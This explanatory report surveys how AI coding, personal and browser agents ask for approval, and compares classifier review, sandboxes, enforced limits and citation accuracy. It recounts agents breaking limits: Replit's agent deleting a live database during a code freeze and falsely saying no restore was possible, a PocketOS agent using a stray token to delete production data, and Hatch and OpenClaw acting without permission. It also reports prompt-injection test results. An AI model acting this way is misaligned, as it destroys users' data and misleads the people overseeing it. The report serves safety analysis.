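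A more serious limit is that the study measured typical review. Anthropic concedes in its March account that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully, and it still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems. Careful reviewers can keep Manual mode, but the change of default works against some of them. Users who had explicitly chosen a mode kept it, but those who were content with the prompts had no reason to choose one, because Manual was already the default. Their new sessions switched to auto mode with a notice.

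Anthropic also did not test an obvious alternative, which is to keep asking people for approval but much less often. The testers had to find one dangerous command in a stream of harmless ones. If Claude Code showed the user only the actions that the classifier would otherwise block, the user in the example above would face about 49 requests instead of thousands, and nearly one in five would be dangerous. People might read those, as they seem to read plans. Wu and colleagues recommend a similar system, in which low-risk actions proceed automatically, risky ones need approval and a few are never allowed.

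Claude Code already supports part of this approach. Customers can require a person's approval whenever the agent sends code to a shared repository or proposes a change for others to merge, even in auto mode, but they have to set this up themselves.

Giving people fewer and better decisions might not work. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by another researcher, Yan, in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Some approved each action, some relied on automated review, and some wrote rules in advance about which consequences to allow. The rules stopped less overreach than either of the other methods. Participants who wrote rules had set the system to ask for their approval in most cases, and they gave it when asked.

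### What Anthropic gains and what it pays

Auto mode has considerable commercial benefits. Anthropic reports that users at Team and Enterprise customers that adopted it complete about 25% more pull requests (code changes submitted for review). The figure doesn't come from an experiment, and developers who adopt new features early may have been more productive to begin with. Longer unattended runs are probably worth more to Anthropic than the 25% increase. Nuro, a customer, runs research agents overnight and has their work ready for review in the morning, which would be impossible if the agents stopped for approval every few minutes.

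Automatic review also costs money. In March, Anthropic warned that auto mode might slightly increase customers' usage and costs. In August, it stopped charging Pro, Max, Ultra and Team subscribers for the classifier and planned to do the same for other customers. This removed a reason for customers to turn the safeguard off. A company may absorb a safeguard's running cost when the safeguard also makes its product more useful, so cost doesn't explain every missing safeguard.

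The software blogger Simon Willison quotes members of the Claude Code team who said, before Anthropic published its results, that almost everyone at the company used auto mode. Staff incidents also show what auto mode prevents. In one, its classifier stopped Claude from publishing a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload of the same report to an internal drive failed. In another, the classifier stopped Claude from shutting down processes across roughly two thousand units of a computing cluster, which would have interrupted other people's training jobs.

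Safety and commercial arguments both favour replacing approval prompts with automatic review, so outsiders cannot tell how much each one mattered. Losses from the remaining mistakes, such as deleted files, fall mainly on users rather than Anthropic, which warns in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". To follow the advice to review high-stakes changes personally, users must recognise those changes in time and switch modes, but a new customer who has never seen an approval prompt may not know that another mode exists.

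### Automatic review in OpenAI's Codex

OpenAI released a similar feature, Auto-review, in April 2026 for much the same reasons. Trębacz and colleagues argue that frequent prompts push users towards granting full access, making overly broad exceptions and approving requests they don't understand. Codex has a different default from Claude Code, however. It normally works inside a sandbox, where it can edit project files and run local commands without asking, and it needs approval only to go beyond the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the feature's documentation, calls it a "reviewer swap" because a second agent answers the requests that a person would otherwise have answered.

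Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them without review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. With manual approval, a person would have had to answer all 720 requests. In tests on artificial cases of an agent overstepping its instructions, the reviewer caught 90.3%, close to the rate in Anthropic's tester study. The two companies used different cases, so these rates can't be used to rank the products.

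The reviewers also receive different information. OpenAI's reviewer gets the results of the agent's earlier actions and the agent's messages to the user, both of which Anthropic deliberately withholds from its own reviewer. This gives OpenAI's reviewer more context for judging whether a request makes sense, but also exposes it to any hostile text in those results. OpenAI's testers found cases in which they could mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and the company doesn't present the feature as a security guarantee.

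When Codex denies a request, it also instructs the agent not to pursue the same outcome by other means. This addresses a complaint from a practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed. After the practitioner refused several of Codex's requests, the agent stopped asking and carried on by another route, leaving the practitioner unsure whether it had respected the refusals. Codex also interrupts the agent's turn after three consecutive denials or ten within the last fifty reviews.

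OpenAI was slower to change the default. In May, *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent* (Vaughan, 2026) reported that Codex still sent approval requests to the user unless somebody turned on automatic review. The sandbox may have made the change less urgent. If the proportions in OpenAI's snapshot are typical, the sandbox had already removed more than nine tenths of the possible interruptions before any human or automatic review.

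Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to directly compare the two products' resistance to prompt injection, using 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times. None of the attacks succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Most of that gap comes from the underlying models. With all permission checks bypassed, an average of only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models, so there were almost none for auto mode to prevent. Against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, 19.03% succeeded, so Auto-review prevented more than two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

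## When personal and browser agents ask before acting

Two months after Anthropic made automatic review the default in Claude Code, it announced Claude Duet, a personal agent that still asks permission for some actions. Duet reads its user's email and calendar, works in its own browser and keeps working while the user's phone is off. Anthropic designed it to check with the user before it sends a message, pays for anything, signs anything or deletes anything, according to a company statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Claude Duet* (2026). Other actions go to the classifier that replaced permission prompts in Claude Code, according to The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic’s personal AI agent*.

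These two decisions are compatible. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands in an afternoon, and many users can't predict what a given command will do. A personal agent might make two or three purchases a week, and users can easily tell whether they want an item such as a €300 coffee machine. Anthropic's experiment on approval fatigue did not test the option of keeping prompts only for a few actions that the user can judge. Duet may eventually show whether people read such prompts more carefully, but in October 2026 it was open only to US subscribers who had joined a waitlist.

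### How five products treat the same four actions

Personal and browser agents may be able to pay, send messages, delete things and change accounts, but public information about when they ask first is uneven. Information on OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Atlas browser and on Perplexity's Comet browser comes from the AI Agent Index, in which Staufer and colleagues describe products as they stood at the end of 2025. Google's undated *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* covers Gemini. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) describes Duet's rules, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* covers its security more fully.

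Meta tested its agent under the code name Hatch, which Kumari still described as upcoming on 8 September 2026 in *How AI agent risks are moving from developer sandboxes to consumers*. Meta released an agent called Muse in the US that same day, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、能動型AIエージェント「Claude Duet」発表 Meta「Muse」と競合* (2026). Muse is therefore probably the finished version of Hatch, but the two have separate rows below because Meta may have changed the rules before release.

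In the table, "general rule" means that there is a broad policy that doesn't name the action in question.

| Product and date | Paying | Sending a message | Deleting | Changing an account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent and Atlas, 31 December 2025 | ChatGPT Agent asks before checkout | General rule: ChatGPT Agent asks if sensitive | General rule: ChatGPT Agent asks if sensitive | General rule: ChatGPT Agent asks if sensitive |
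| Comet, 31 December 2025 | General rule: proceeds once started | General rule: proceeds once started | General rule: proceeds once started | General rule: proceeds once started |
| Gemini, undated | General rule: asks if high-impact | General rule: asks if high-impact | General rule: asks if high-impact | General rule: asks if high-impact; the user signs in |
| Claude Duet, October 2026 | Asks every time | Asks, at least if the message may be sensitive | Asks | Asks before creating one; other changes undocumented |
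| Hatch in testing, September 2026 (press account) | General rule: asks if sensitive | General rule: asks if sensitive | General rule: asks if sensitive | General rule: asks if sensitive |
| Muse, October 2026 (press account) | Asks | Asks before sending email | Undocumented | Undocumented |

The rules are clearest for payments and vaguest for account changes. Under a general rule, the developer decides which actions are sensitive, and a user may not learn whether cancelling a subscription is one of them until the agent has done it without asking. Duet's statement quoted by ETV Bharat covers all messages, but Help Net Security mentions only "potentially sensitive" ones, so it is unclear whether a shop owner would have to approve every routine reply.

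Staufer and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, ChatGPT Agent required approval for sensitive operations such as checkout, whereas Perplexity's Comet carried on by itself once the user had started it. They gave Comet the highest autonomy rating in their survey and found no safety tests of it by Perplexity or anyone else.

However, their figures leave some doubt about Comet. They count four browser agents that ask before high-risk steps such as payments, and they name two, Comet and Browser Use, that don't let users get involved during a task. The survey includes only five browser agents, so either at least one product belongs to both groups, or the four include a product from another category, such as ChatGPT Agent. These are also the oldest entries in the table, and both companies may have changed their rules since. Rooprai reports in *Anthropic unveils Claude Duet AI agent app* that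 OpenAI has added other agents, called "dots", which work across apps such as Slack and Microsoft Teams.

### Approval that the agent cannot give itself

In February 2026, an AI security researcher at Meta reported that OpenClaw, an open-source agent, had deleted emails from her inbox, although she had told it to recommend deletions and wait for her approval. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), cites the case as an example of an agent going beyond its user's intent. The case also shows that a confirmation rule is weak when it exists only as an instruction, because a language model may misread the instruction or lose track of it. Here, nothing else prevented the agent from deleting emails without approval.

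A more reliable design puts the approval step in software outside the model. When Duet proposes an action that needs approval, the user sees a card with the action, its destination and its content, including any recipients. The agent can't answer the card, and text it reads on a website can't trigger an answer. A separate automated check, also outside the model, assesses whether the action matches what the user wanted, but the action goes ahead only if the user approves it.

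This guarantees that the user gets the question but not that they think about it, so the contents of the card matter. If it shows only "Send invoice to Maria", the user may not notice that the agent has picked the wrong Maria. A full address gives them a chance to notice.

Google also uses a second AI system to decide when Gemini should ask. Its Action Safety Agent compares the user's original request, the steps taken so far and the exact details of the next action. If the action has real-world impact, Gemini pauses for confirmation, even if the user has chosen "Always allow" for that website or tool. Duet requires approval for every payment and new account, including during background routines. These requirements guard against the kind of broad exceptions that weakened the prompts in Claude Code.

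### Actions that approval cannot unlock

Duet won't carry out some actions even if the user approves them. Help Net Security lists accessing someone else's account, trading securities and moving money between bank accounts. These prohibitions don't interrupt users with approval requests, and approval fatigue can't weaken them. But users must do these jobs themselves, including harmless ones such as moving €50 into their own savings account.

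The size of the possible loss doesn't explain where Anthropic drew the line. Mynavi News reports that the company's examples of what Duet can do include preparing and running payroll in Gusto, a payroll service. A month's wages for ten employees is far more than most people move into savings. One possible explanation is that payroll software already holds a list of employees and their pay, while a bank transfer could go to anyone, but this is a guess.

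Duet has similar limits on what it may disclose. Anthropic instructs it never to share passwords, full card or bank account numbers, or government identification numbers, so a traveller whose hotel asks for a passport number would probably have to enter it personally. Duet may share health and financial details with the user's explicit consent, and an instruction to send them can count as consent. A classifier checks outgoing messages and browser uploads for sensitive information. If it blocks a message, Duet can remove the sensitive part and submit a new version for approval. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier may miss sensitive information or flag harmless messages.

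Google blocks a different set of actions at the start of a task, including spam, bulk purchasing and unauthorised collection of data from websites. Asking the user for approval would help little, because these actions harm other people. Someone who wants to buy up every ticket for a concert would approve each purchase.

### Watching the agent and taking over from it

Some products let the user supervise sensitive steps as they happen. Staufer and colleagues found this feature, often called watch mode, in five of the thirty agents, including ChatGPT Agent and Atlas. It suits pages where it is hard to predict which click will cause harm, such as bank account settings. However, it requires more of the user than any other safeguard here, because they have to pay attention throughout and may not react before the agent clicks. It also can't protect users who leave the agent running unattended.

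Handing the browser back to the user takes less of their time. In Google's example, a user asks Gemini why last month's electricity bill was $389. Gemini opens the utility's website and gives the user control of the browser at the sign-in page. After the user signs in and hands control back, Gemini downloads the statements and finds that the heat pump has been starting at about 4 p.m., when electricity is expensive. It can compare tariffs and draft a message to the company by itself. If the user later asks it to log back in and switch to a cheaper tariff, they have to take over again at the sign-in page.

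The handoff keeps the password away from the model, but it doesn't control what the agent does after the user signs in. A Gemini user who has signed in to the utility account still depends on the Action Safety Agent to stop an unwanted change of tariff.

Anthropic avoids a full handoff by having Duet users type passwords into a form in the Claude app. The form encrypts the password and sends it directly to the browser, so the model never sees it. This is quicker than a full handoff, but fraudsters could imitate the form. Anthropic warns that genuine requests appear only in the Claude app or on claude.ai, during a sign-in that the user has started.

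### What went wrong in Meta's tests of Hatch

The public knows about Hatch's mistakes through the press. The Information's *Inside Meta’s Efforts* was the original report, and Kumari relays its account of the tests. In August 2026, a Meta employee reported that Hatch had gone into Gmail and then changed the password for a health-tracking account without asking. In other tests, the agent:

- sent an email without permission;
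- moved Chase travel points into a hospitality account when it was supposed to do something else;
- directed an employee to place an order on a scam website;
- revealed a password stored in a Gmail account set up for the agent.

Kumari's article includes no comment from Meta on these incidents. But The Information reported that Meta built a "hard gate" that makes Hatch pause for approval before certain sensitive actions. Meta also added a vault for password-reset links and two-factor codes, and checks for malicious or fraudulent websites.

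Confirmation prompts alone would not have prevented all of these incidents. They could have stopped the password change, the email and the transfer of points if the employees had read and refused the requests. They would have done little about the scam website, because the employee was placing the order and presumably believed the shop was real. Prompts are also poorly suited to preventing the password disclosure, since an agent can reveal a password in an ordinary reply. The vault and the website checks address these last two cases better.

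The password change also shows how much access a user grants by connecting an inbox. Many websites send password-reset links by email, so an agent that can read those links may be able to take control of the user's accounts on those sites. Someone who connects Gmail for help with email probably doesn't intend to grant that much access.

An error rate can't be calculated from these incidents because the number of tasks Hatch completed without trouble is unknown. But the mistakes happened with real accounts, not only in artificial tests. Internal testing is the right time to find them. By October, according to Mynavi News, the released Muse asked for approval before sending emails and making purchases.

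### Why prompt injection makes confirmation more valuable

Kumari points out that prompt injection can make a chatbot give a bad answer, but it can make an agent take a real action. If a chatbot recommends a dubious shop, the user can look at the website and decide not to buy anything. An agent with a stored payment method can buy from the shop before the user has seen its name. A confirmation prompt gives the user a chance to stop the purchase even if nobody has detected the hidden instructions, because the user only has to recognise that they never asked for it.

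Developers need this second chance because their other defences are imperfect. Google scans incoming material for hidden instructions and trains Gemini to treat websites and emails as information, but it acknowledges that "no detector catches every injection attempt." Browser agents need confirmation most, and Staufer and colleagues report that documented security incidents were concentrated in them. They also report that researchers found several prompt injection vulnerabilities in Comet during 2025. A product that acts without approval has one fewer barrier if such an attack gets past its other defences. The survey doesn't establish that Comet customers lost money through these vulnerabilities.

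Confirmation also has gaps here, because private information can leak while an agent is browsing and users don't want to approve every page it opens. Google therefore uses fixed rules, outside the model, to restrict which addresses Gemini can open or send information to. Some recent models also resist injection well, as the Trajectory Labs tests of Claude suggest. If personal agents prove as resistant, their confirmation prompts may be useful mainly for catching ordinary mistakes, such as choosing the wrong Maria.

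### What an interruption costs and what a mistake costs

Anthropic and Google have both given safety reasons for having their agents ask less often. Anthropic told users that "too many requests teach people to tap through them" and promised to keep adjusting how often Duet asks. Google argues that human oversight can work in practice only if Gemini doesn't interrupt users during routine research. Neither statement mentions refunds, lost customers or competition, so the commercial motives below are inferred from the companies' situation.

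Suppose an agent saves its user ten minutes on each purchase and each approval takes ten seconds. One prompt at checkout uses less than 2% of the time saved. If the agent asked before each of forty clicks, the approvals would take almost seven minutes, or two thirds of the time saved. Suppose also that returning a wrong purchase takes half an hour, as long as 180 approvals. If the user always notices mistakes at the checkout prompt, it saves time overall when more than one purchase in 180 would otherwise go wrong. If the user notices only half of them, more than one purchase in 90 would have to go wrong for the prompt to save time.

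These numbers are invented, but they help explain why agents often ask before payments and rarely before individual clicks. They also leave out the loss of trust. A customer who receives the wrong coffee machine may never let the agent shop again, which costs the developer more than one refund. Companies therefore have a reason to make agents ask before payments even if the law doesn't require it.

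Muse's early success suggests that a few prompts don't put consumers off. The app asks before making purchases or sending emails, and on 18 September it overtook ChatGPT to become the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, according to Mynavi News. This is weak evidence, because people download an app before they see its prompts and may abandon it later. Still, companies that leave out payment confirmation because they fear losing customers have some reason to reconsider, since Muse attracted many with it.

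Payment companies can also ask for confirmation. Muse and Duet both support Link, a digital wallet from the payment company Stripe. When someone buys through Duet, Link asks them to approve the item and the amount, then pays with a virtual card so that the shop never receives the real card number. Stripe has its own reasons to prevent disputed purchases because it handles payments for many businesses. An agent developer can get this protection without building it, but only when the customer pays through Link.

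### Merchants and agents with divided loyalties

Merchants have their own reasons to want control over agents. The Indian Express reports that Amazon blocked Muse from its shopping site shortly after Muse launched, citing privacy and security risks. Amazon had earlier threatened legal action over Comet because the browser didn't identify itself as an agent. Perplexity argues that agents may ignore websites' rules for automated visitors because they "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch content for a user.

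The security concern has merit because an agent usually signs in with its user's credentials, so the shop can't tell the agent from the user. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that the shop therefore can't refuse requests that go beyond what the user authorised. ChatGPT Agent was the only product in the AI Agent Index that attached a cryptographic signature to its web requests, which lets a website verify where they come from. A shop that recognises an agent could require a person to confirm the order, but it could also block the agent, which gives a developer a commercial reason not to identify its agent.

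Amazon also competes with the websites its agent buys from. The agent, "Buy for Me", was introduced in April 2025 and buys products from other websites without the customer leaving the Amazon app. In May 2026 Amazon moved this ability into Alexa for Shopping, which draws on a customer's shopping history, preferences and audio data. Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that Amazon has an incentive to keep customers in its app, collect data on their purchases from rivals and perhaps steer them towards its advertisers. Customers aren't told how the agent weighs Amazon's products against the alternatives. The brief doesn't document a case in which the agent steered a customer to a worse product.

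A confirmation prompt offers little protection against this kind of steering. Genasci Smith and colleagues imagine a travel agent that books an expensive affiliated hotel and never mentions cheaper hotels with better reviews. The user might check the dates, price and cancellation terms, find them correct and approve the booking. They can't object to the omission because they don't know about the other hotels, so the company profits at their expense even though the safeguard works as designed.

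Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore propose a duty of loyalty for companies that develop or deploy agents in high-stakes consumer settings. The companies would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, and they could not steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially harm the users' interests. They would need informed consent to use data from an errand for any other purpose. The agent would need the user's consent before taking certain high-stakes actions. The brief rejects requiring human approval for everything, because that "would undermine the purpose of agents in the first place."

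The proposal's consent obligation is close to what Anthropic and Google already describe. Its other obligations are more demanding because they could require a company to give up revenue from referrals or advertising, which adding a payment prompt does not. A draft bill by US senator Mark Warner, published in June 2026, would also prohibit agents from benefiting their providers at users' expense, but its prospects are uncertain.

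Enforcement would be difficult because a customer who overpays by €20 for a hotel may never discover it, and few would sue over that amount. Genasci Smith and colleagues also want companies to report incidents involving consumer agents to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. These would include unauthorised actions, financial damage and serious departures from a user's instructions. Hatch's password change would count, but it happened while Meta employees were testing the agent, and a rule for consumer products might not apply before launch.

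## The database deleted by Replit's agent and the protections added afterwards

Confirmation prompts work only if somebody reads them, but software engineers have long relied on protections that need no one's attention at the critical moment, such as a separate database for testing, a password that lets its holder read data but not change it, and a backup. Replit is a platform where people build apps by describing them in plain language. In July 2025, its coding agent was able to delete a customer's live database because some of these protections were missing.

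### What happened in July 2025

The customer was Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, an online community for people who run software businesses. He had spent nine days building an app around a database of business contacts and had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the code. According to SaaStr, the agent received eleven warnings in capital letters. SFist (2025) reports that the agent also had instructions to show every proposed change before making it.

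On 17 July, the agent's database queries returned no results, and it ran destructive commands against the live data, deleting records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had "panicked". That answer is poor evidence of the cause, because a language model asked to explain a mistake will write a plausible explanation whether or not it is true.

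The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried Replit's rollback feature anyway, and it worked. 80 Level quotes him asking afterwards, "why did it not know about how this feature worked?" If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that Replit still had.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded publicly on 20 July and offered a refund. He called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible" (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*).

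### Which protections Replit had

Professional developers normally experiment on a development database filled with test data, separate from the production database that customers use, so a bad command during development destroys nothing of value. They also restrict credentials, the passwords and digital keys that programs use, so that each program can do only what its job requires, and they keep backups that they can restore in one step. A planning mode, in which an agent can discuss changes but not make them, is newer, but it resembles the practice of reviewing a change before applying it.

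| Protection | Replit before the deletion | Replit afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Separate databases | One database for development and live data | Separate databases in beta for new apps from July 2025, with existing apps to follow |
| Restricted credentials | The agent could change live data | The agent works only on the development database by default |
| One-step restore | Available, but the agent denied it | Replit gave the agent access to its documentation and improved the restore feature |
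| Planning mode | None | Promised in July 2025 and later released as Plan Mode |

The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that reversed database changes. The backup was on by default, but it nearly failed in practice because the agent could not look up how Replit worked.

Customers could have separate databases only if they knew to ask. In *Multiple Databases?*, an undated thread on Replit's user forum, a user passes on advice from Replit's support staff to create a second project for the live app and copy the code across. Lemkin didn't know he needed to do this, and SaaStr admits that "we never thought preview and dev databases would be … the same single database."

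The new protections have limits. According to Replit's announcement of Plan Mode, carried by PulseAugur, the agent's ordinary mode, now called Build mode, remains the default. SaaStr objects that a planning mode doesn't enforce a code freeze, because the agent can change code once the user leaves that mode. Recovery also depends partly on what the customer pays. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, every plan includes rollback for the development database, but customers on the Core plan can restore a production database only to a point within the past seven days.

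### Why a product for beginners used one database

Using one database for both development and the live app made the product simpler. Thom explains in *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit* that it made changes easier but created risks when customers published their apps. Suppose a shop owner asks the agent to add a delivery date to every order. With one database, the agent adds the field and the live app can use it immediately. With separate databases, somebody must also change the production database at the same moment the new code goes live, without losing existing orders. Developers call this a migration. Replit had to automate migrations before beginners could use separate databases, and it chose to do so with a conventional program that gives predictable results.

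Some customers disliked having separate development and production databases. In *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a forum user calls the separation "a little annoying" and asks how to go back. Another suggests connecting the live app to the development database, which would undo the protection. In *Support for moving and updating databases between dev and production*, a user who has worked with databases since 1989 couldn't find a way to convert a text field in a live database into a fixed list of options.

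Richard Bird, chief security officer at Singulr AI, told CPO Magazine that it was unconscionable for Replit to add such basic protections after 30 million users had signed up. He has a point, because beginners are the customers least likely to notice that a second database is missing. A single database is reasonable for a prototype that nobody else uses, but it became dangerous when customers could publish the prototype and fill it with real records while the agent kept the same access.

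### Why an instruction is weaker than an enforced limit

A model may misread or lose an instruction such as "do not change anything", as happened when OpenClaw deleted emails. If the model then produces a forbidden command, the instruction can't stop the command from running.

If the agent's database account is read-only, a limit set outside the model, the database rejects any deletion, whatever the agent has read or concluded. Lemkin warned the agent eleven times to respect the freeze, which a read-only account would have enforced for the database.

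Small failure rates also add up. If an instruction prevents a forbidden action 9,999 times out of 10,000, an agent that faces 1,000 such choices a day will still break the rule about once every ten days. Repeating the instruction in capital letters may lower the failure rate, but a company with millions of customers will still see failures.

Enforced limits can fail in a different way, if somebody sets them incorrectly. A read-only account also blocks changes the user wants, so an irritated user may give the agent full access and forget to revoke it.

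### What a sandbox prevents and what it costs

A sandbox applies the same principle to a whole computer. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists three mandatory controls. The sandbox must block connections to unapproved websites, block changes to files outside the project folder, and stop the agent from editing its own configuration files, even if the user approves the edit. NVIDIA wrote the guidance mainly to address prompt injection, but these controls also limit the damage from an agent's own mistakes.

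NVIDIA recommends that the operating system enforce these limits. A coding product can inspect a command before running it, but if the command starts a script, the product can't inspect what the script does next. The operating system can restrict the script and anything it launches. In *Critical incident*, a post on the forum of the coding product Cursor, a user reports that Cursor's agent left the project and deleted their Documents folder. Cursor's staff replied that the product's protection for files outside the project covered its editing tools but not typed commands, and that Windows then had no equivalent of the sandbox Cursor used on Macs.

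The main drawback of sandboxing is the setup. Anthropic calls it "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring, and anything that requires access to the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. An agent with no network access can't download a software library, test a payment service or publish an app. The user can permit each of these connections, but every exception takes time and gives the agent another way to do damage. NVIDIA acknowledges that no single list of permitted actions suits everyone. It suggests giving the agent free access inside the project folder, allowing a short list of approved exceptions and having the agent ask the user about most other things.

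A sandbox also can't protect anything the agent is allowed to reach from inside it. Replit runs each customer's development environment in an isolated cloud sandbox, according to its *Defense in Depth*. This helps keep an agent away from other customers' projects, but it wouldn't have protected Lemkin's records, because his agent had legitimate access to the database that held them.

### The PocketOS deletion in April 2026

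Nine months later, a different agent deleted the production data of PocketOS, a company that makes software car rental firms use to manage bookings. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent ran into a login problem during routine work in a test environment and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

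The agent found an access token, a kind of digital key, in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed the agent to delete production data. In nine seconds, one request deleted the database and the backups that Railway kept in the same volume. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. Crane spent the next day helping rental firms, which had chosen neither Cursor nor Railway, rebuild their bookings from payment records and emails while customers were arriving to collect cars.

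Crane had given the agent written safety rules, which it quoted back to him after breaking them. He concluded that "system prompts are advisory, not enforcing." In March, Anthropic had already described similar behaviour by an agent that met a login error and searched for other credentials. It had designed auto mode in Claude Code to block such searches, but PocketOS used Anthropic's model inside Cursor's product, so that protection did not apply.

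Railway later recovered all the data. In Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the company explains that customers who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to undo it, while deletions sent directly by software took effect immediately. Within days, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to those requests and delayed the deletion of backups. It disputes Crane's claim that customers could not limit a token's permissions, but concedes that its setup process didn't make the choice obvious and promised to revisit the design.

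A delay of this kind places an unusually small burden on users and the provider. Users don't have to do anything, their legitimate work isn't blocked, and the provider needs little more than two days of storage. But the delay helps only if someone notices the loss in time, and it covers only deletions made through Railway. An agent connected directly to a database could still erase its records without deleting the volume.

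Five weeks after the deletion, Cursor added a mode called Auto-review in version 3.6, which VibeCodeHQ dates to 29 May. According to Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode*, commands on the user's approved list run immediately, others run in a sandbox where possible, and an action classifier reviews the rest. Auto-review was the default by 23 June, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026). However, Cursor described the approved list and the classifier as best-effort guardrails rather than hard security boundaries.

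Auto-review might have stopped the request to Railway, since the sandbox restricts network access and the classifier might have blocked it. But if Crane had put the command for sending web requests on his approved list, the command would have run without either check. There is no evidence that the PocketOS incident prompted the change. Cursor presented Auto-review as a way to let agents work longer with fewer interruptions and did not mention the incident.

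### Whether incidents lead companies to add protections

Masad announced protections within three days, and the main one, separate databases, reached some customers the same month. Replit had probably planned the separate databases before the deletion. It announced them in an undated post, along with a security scanner from a company called Semgrep. Semgrep's *From idea to (secure) app*, about the same scanner, advertises a webinar on 22 May, so Replit's announcement probably came before the deletion. The incident may therefore have brought the launch forward by weeks or months without being its original cause. The agent's access to documentation is clearer evidence that accidents make companies act, because it corrected a fault that Lemkin had just exposed.

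Replit's accident was in the international press in July 2025, but not every company added similar protections. In April 2026, Railway still let software delete production data immediately. On 30 July 2026, a year after Lemkin lost his records, Prisma, which makes tools for managing databases, published *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*. In the article, Madden (2026) assumes that readers have seen posts about such deletions, and blames the tools rather than the agents.

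On the same day, a Russian security site reported another deletion. In *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), Antipov (2026) describes how Claude Opus 5 mistook a production environment for a test one. This time, backups restored only part of the data. Such cases show that one company's protections don't cover customers of other products. They don't prove that the newer protections fail, since far more people now use agents and nobody has counted the accidents that were prevented.

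Publicity may explain part of the difference. Lemkin and Crane both had an audience, and each got a public response from a chief executive within days. An ordinary customer has less influence. In *Production Data Loss Incident Caused by Cursor Agent Shell Command*, another user reports losing live data, and Cursor's staff reply that engineers are working on better guardrails. In the meantime, the staff advise the user to turn off automatic commands and write safety rules for the agent, although written rules had not protected Lemkin or Crane.

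## Source citation in AI search and research tools

A wrong answer can be harder to notice than a deleted database. Source citations should make wrong answers easier to catch, and AI companies have adopted them more readily than sandboxes or separate databases. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes web search as standard at all the major model developers. Each developer also offers a "deep research" mode, which gathers many pages and writes a long report with links. These modes cite sources by default. But AI citations are often ineffective, because many links lead to pages that don't support the claims beside them.

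### How a system attaches a source

In retrieval-augmented generation, the system fetches pages first and adds links as it writes. If a user asks when a museum closes on Sundays, the system finds the museum's website and links to it after "5 p.m." The linked page should be the source of the fact, but the model may have seen only the short extract in the search results. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited.

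A system can also write the answer first and look for matching documents afterwards. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, built such a system for an experiment. ChatGPT answered a question from memory, and the software then searched Google for the text of the answer and attached the top results. Those pages may well support the answer, but ChatGPT didn't use them to write it.

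Matching can also repair faulty citations. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that compares each claim with the passage it cites. If the passage doesn't support the claim, the program looks for a better one among the passages the system has already retrieved, and flags the claim if it finds none.

A model that can't search has to generate references from its training, and it may make them up. It has learned the format of court citations, so it can produce a convincing one for a case that never happened. Rao and colleagues mention *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a New York lawyer filed a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had made up. The court sanctioned the lawyer in 2023, so the user was penalized for the false references and OpenAI was not.

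Models with search sometimes invent references too. Rao and colleagues looked up dead links in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to see whether the pages had once existed. If the archive had no copy, the model had probably made up the address. None of the dead links from four OpenAI models with search had an archived copy, which suggests that the models weren't copying addresses from their search results, though the samples were small, at about 300 to 400 links per model. About 65% of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research agent were to pages that had once existed.

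### Citation precision and citation recall

Researchers often score citations on precision and recall, two measures that *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) credits to ALCE, a test that Gao and colleagues published in 2023. Precision is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to. Recall is the share of claims that have a supporting source.

Suppose a user asks about a new railway line and gets an answer with ten factual claims. Eight of the claims have one or two links each, for a total of 12. A reader opens all 12 links and finds that nine support the claim beside them. Three claims have two supporting links each and three have one, so the nine links support six of the ten claims.

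- Citation precision is 9 ÷ 12, or 75%.
- Citation recall is 6 ÷ 10, or 60%.

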